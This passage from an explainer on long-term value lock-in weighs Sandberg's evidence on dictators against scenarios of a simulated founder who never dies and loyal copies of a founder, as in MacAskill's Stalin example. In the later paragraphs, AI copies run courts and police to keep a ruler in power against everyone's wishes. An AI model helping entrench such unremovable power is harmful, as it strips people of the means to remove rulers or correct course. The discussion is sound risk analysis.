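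Forethought also warns that people may learn to choose the values of those who come after them. Most new minds might be AI systems built with whatever preferences their makers wanted, and parents might be able to choose their children's preferences too. One generation could then replace another without any change in values, even if nobody lived forever and no founder had been simulated.

### A ruler who never dies

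A simulated founder with the final say could keep his rules without persuading the young. All 1,000 members of the church could come to favour women priests, and he could still refuse. Their opinions would matter only if they could remove him, ignore him or leave. Colleagues who disagreed with him could not outlive him the way Deng's allies outlived Mao.

If people still carried out a simulated ruler's orders, Sandberg's evidence would apply to some extent. Most dictators lose power to people around them, and officials who tired of a simulated ruler could switch him off or replace him with a version that agreed with them. Officials would also retire and die, so he would stay in power only if each new generation chose to obey him. An undying ruler with human staff might outlast an ordinary dictator, but the record of dictators does not suggest that he would usually last for centuries.

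Copies of the founder, as in MacAskill's example of Stalin, would remove that weakness if they stayed loyal. Officials would never retire, and there would be no ambitious younger colleagues waiting for promotion. Sandberg's four years would then be a poor guide, because every dictator in his data depended on human supporters. The worry is most serious in this case, but history contains no example to test it against, so it rests on the arguments about loyal AI and a dominant institution.

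If people never aged, Sandberg would limit how long anyone could hold the same job, perhaps to a century. A term limit would create the vacancies that death creates now, and it could apply to a simulated founder as easily as to a living president. It would work only if someone other than the founder could enforce it, which would be impossible if his copies ran the courts and the police and wanted him to stay.
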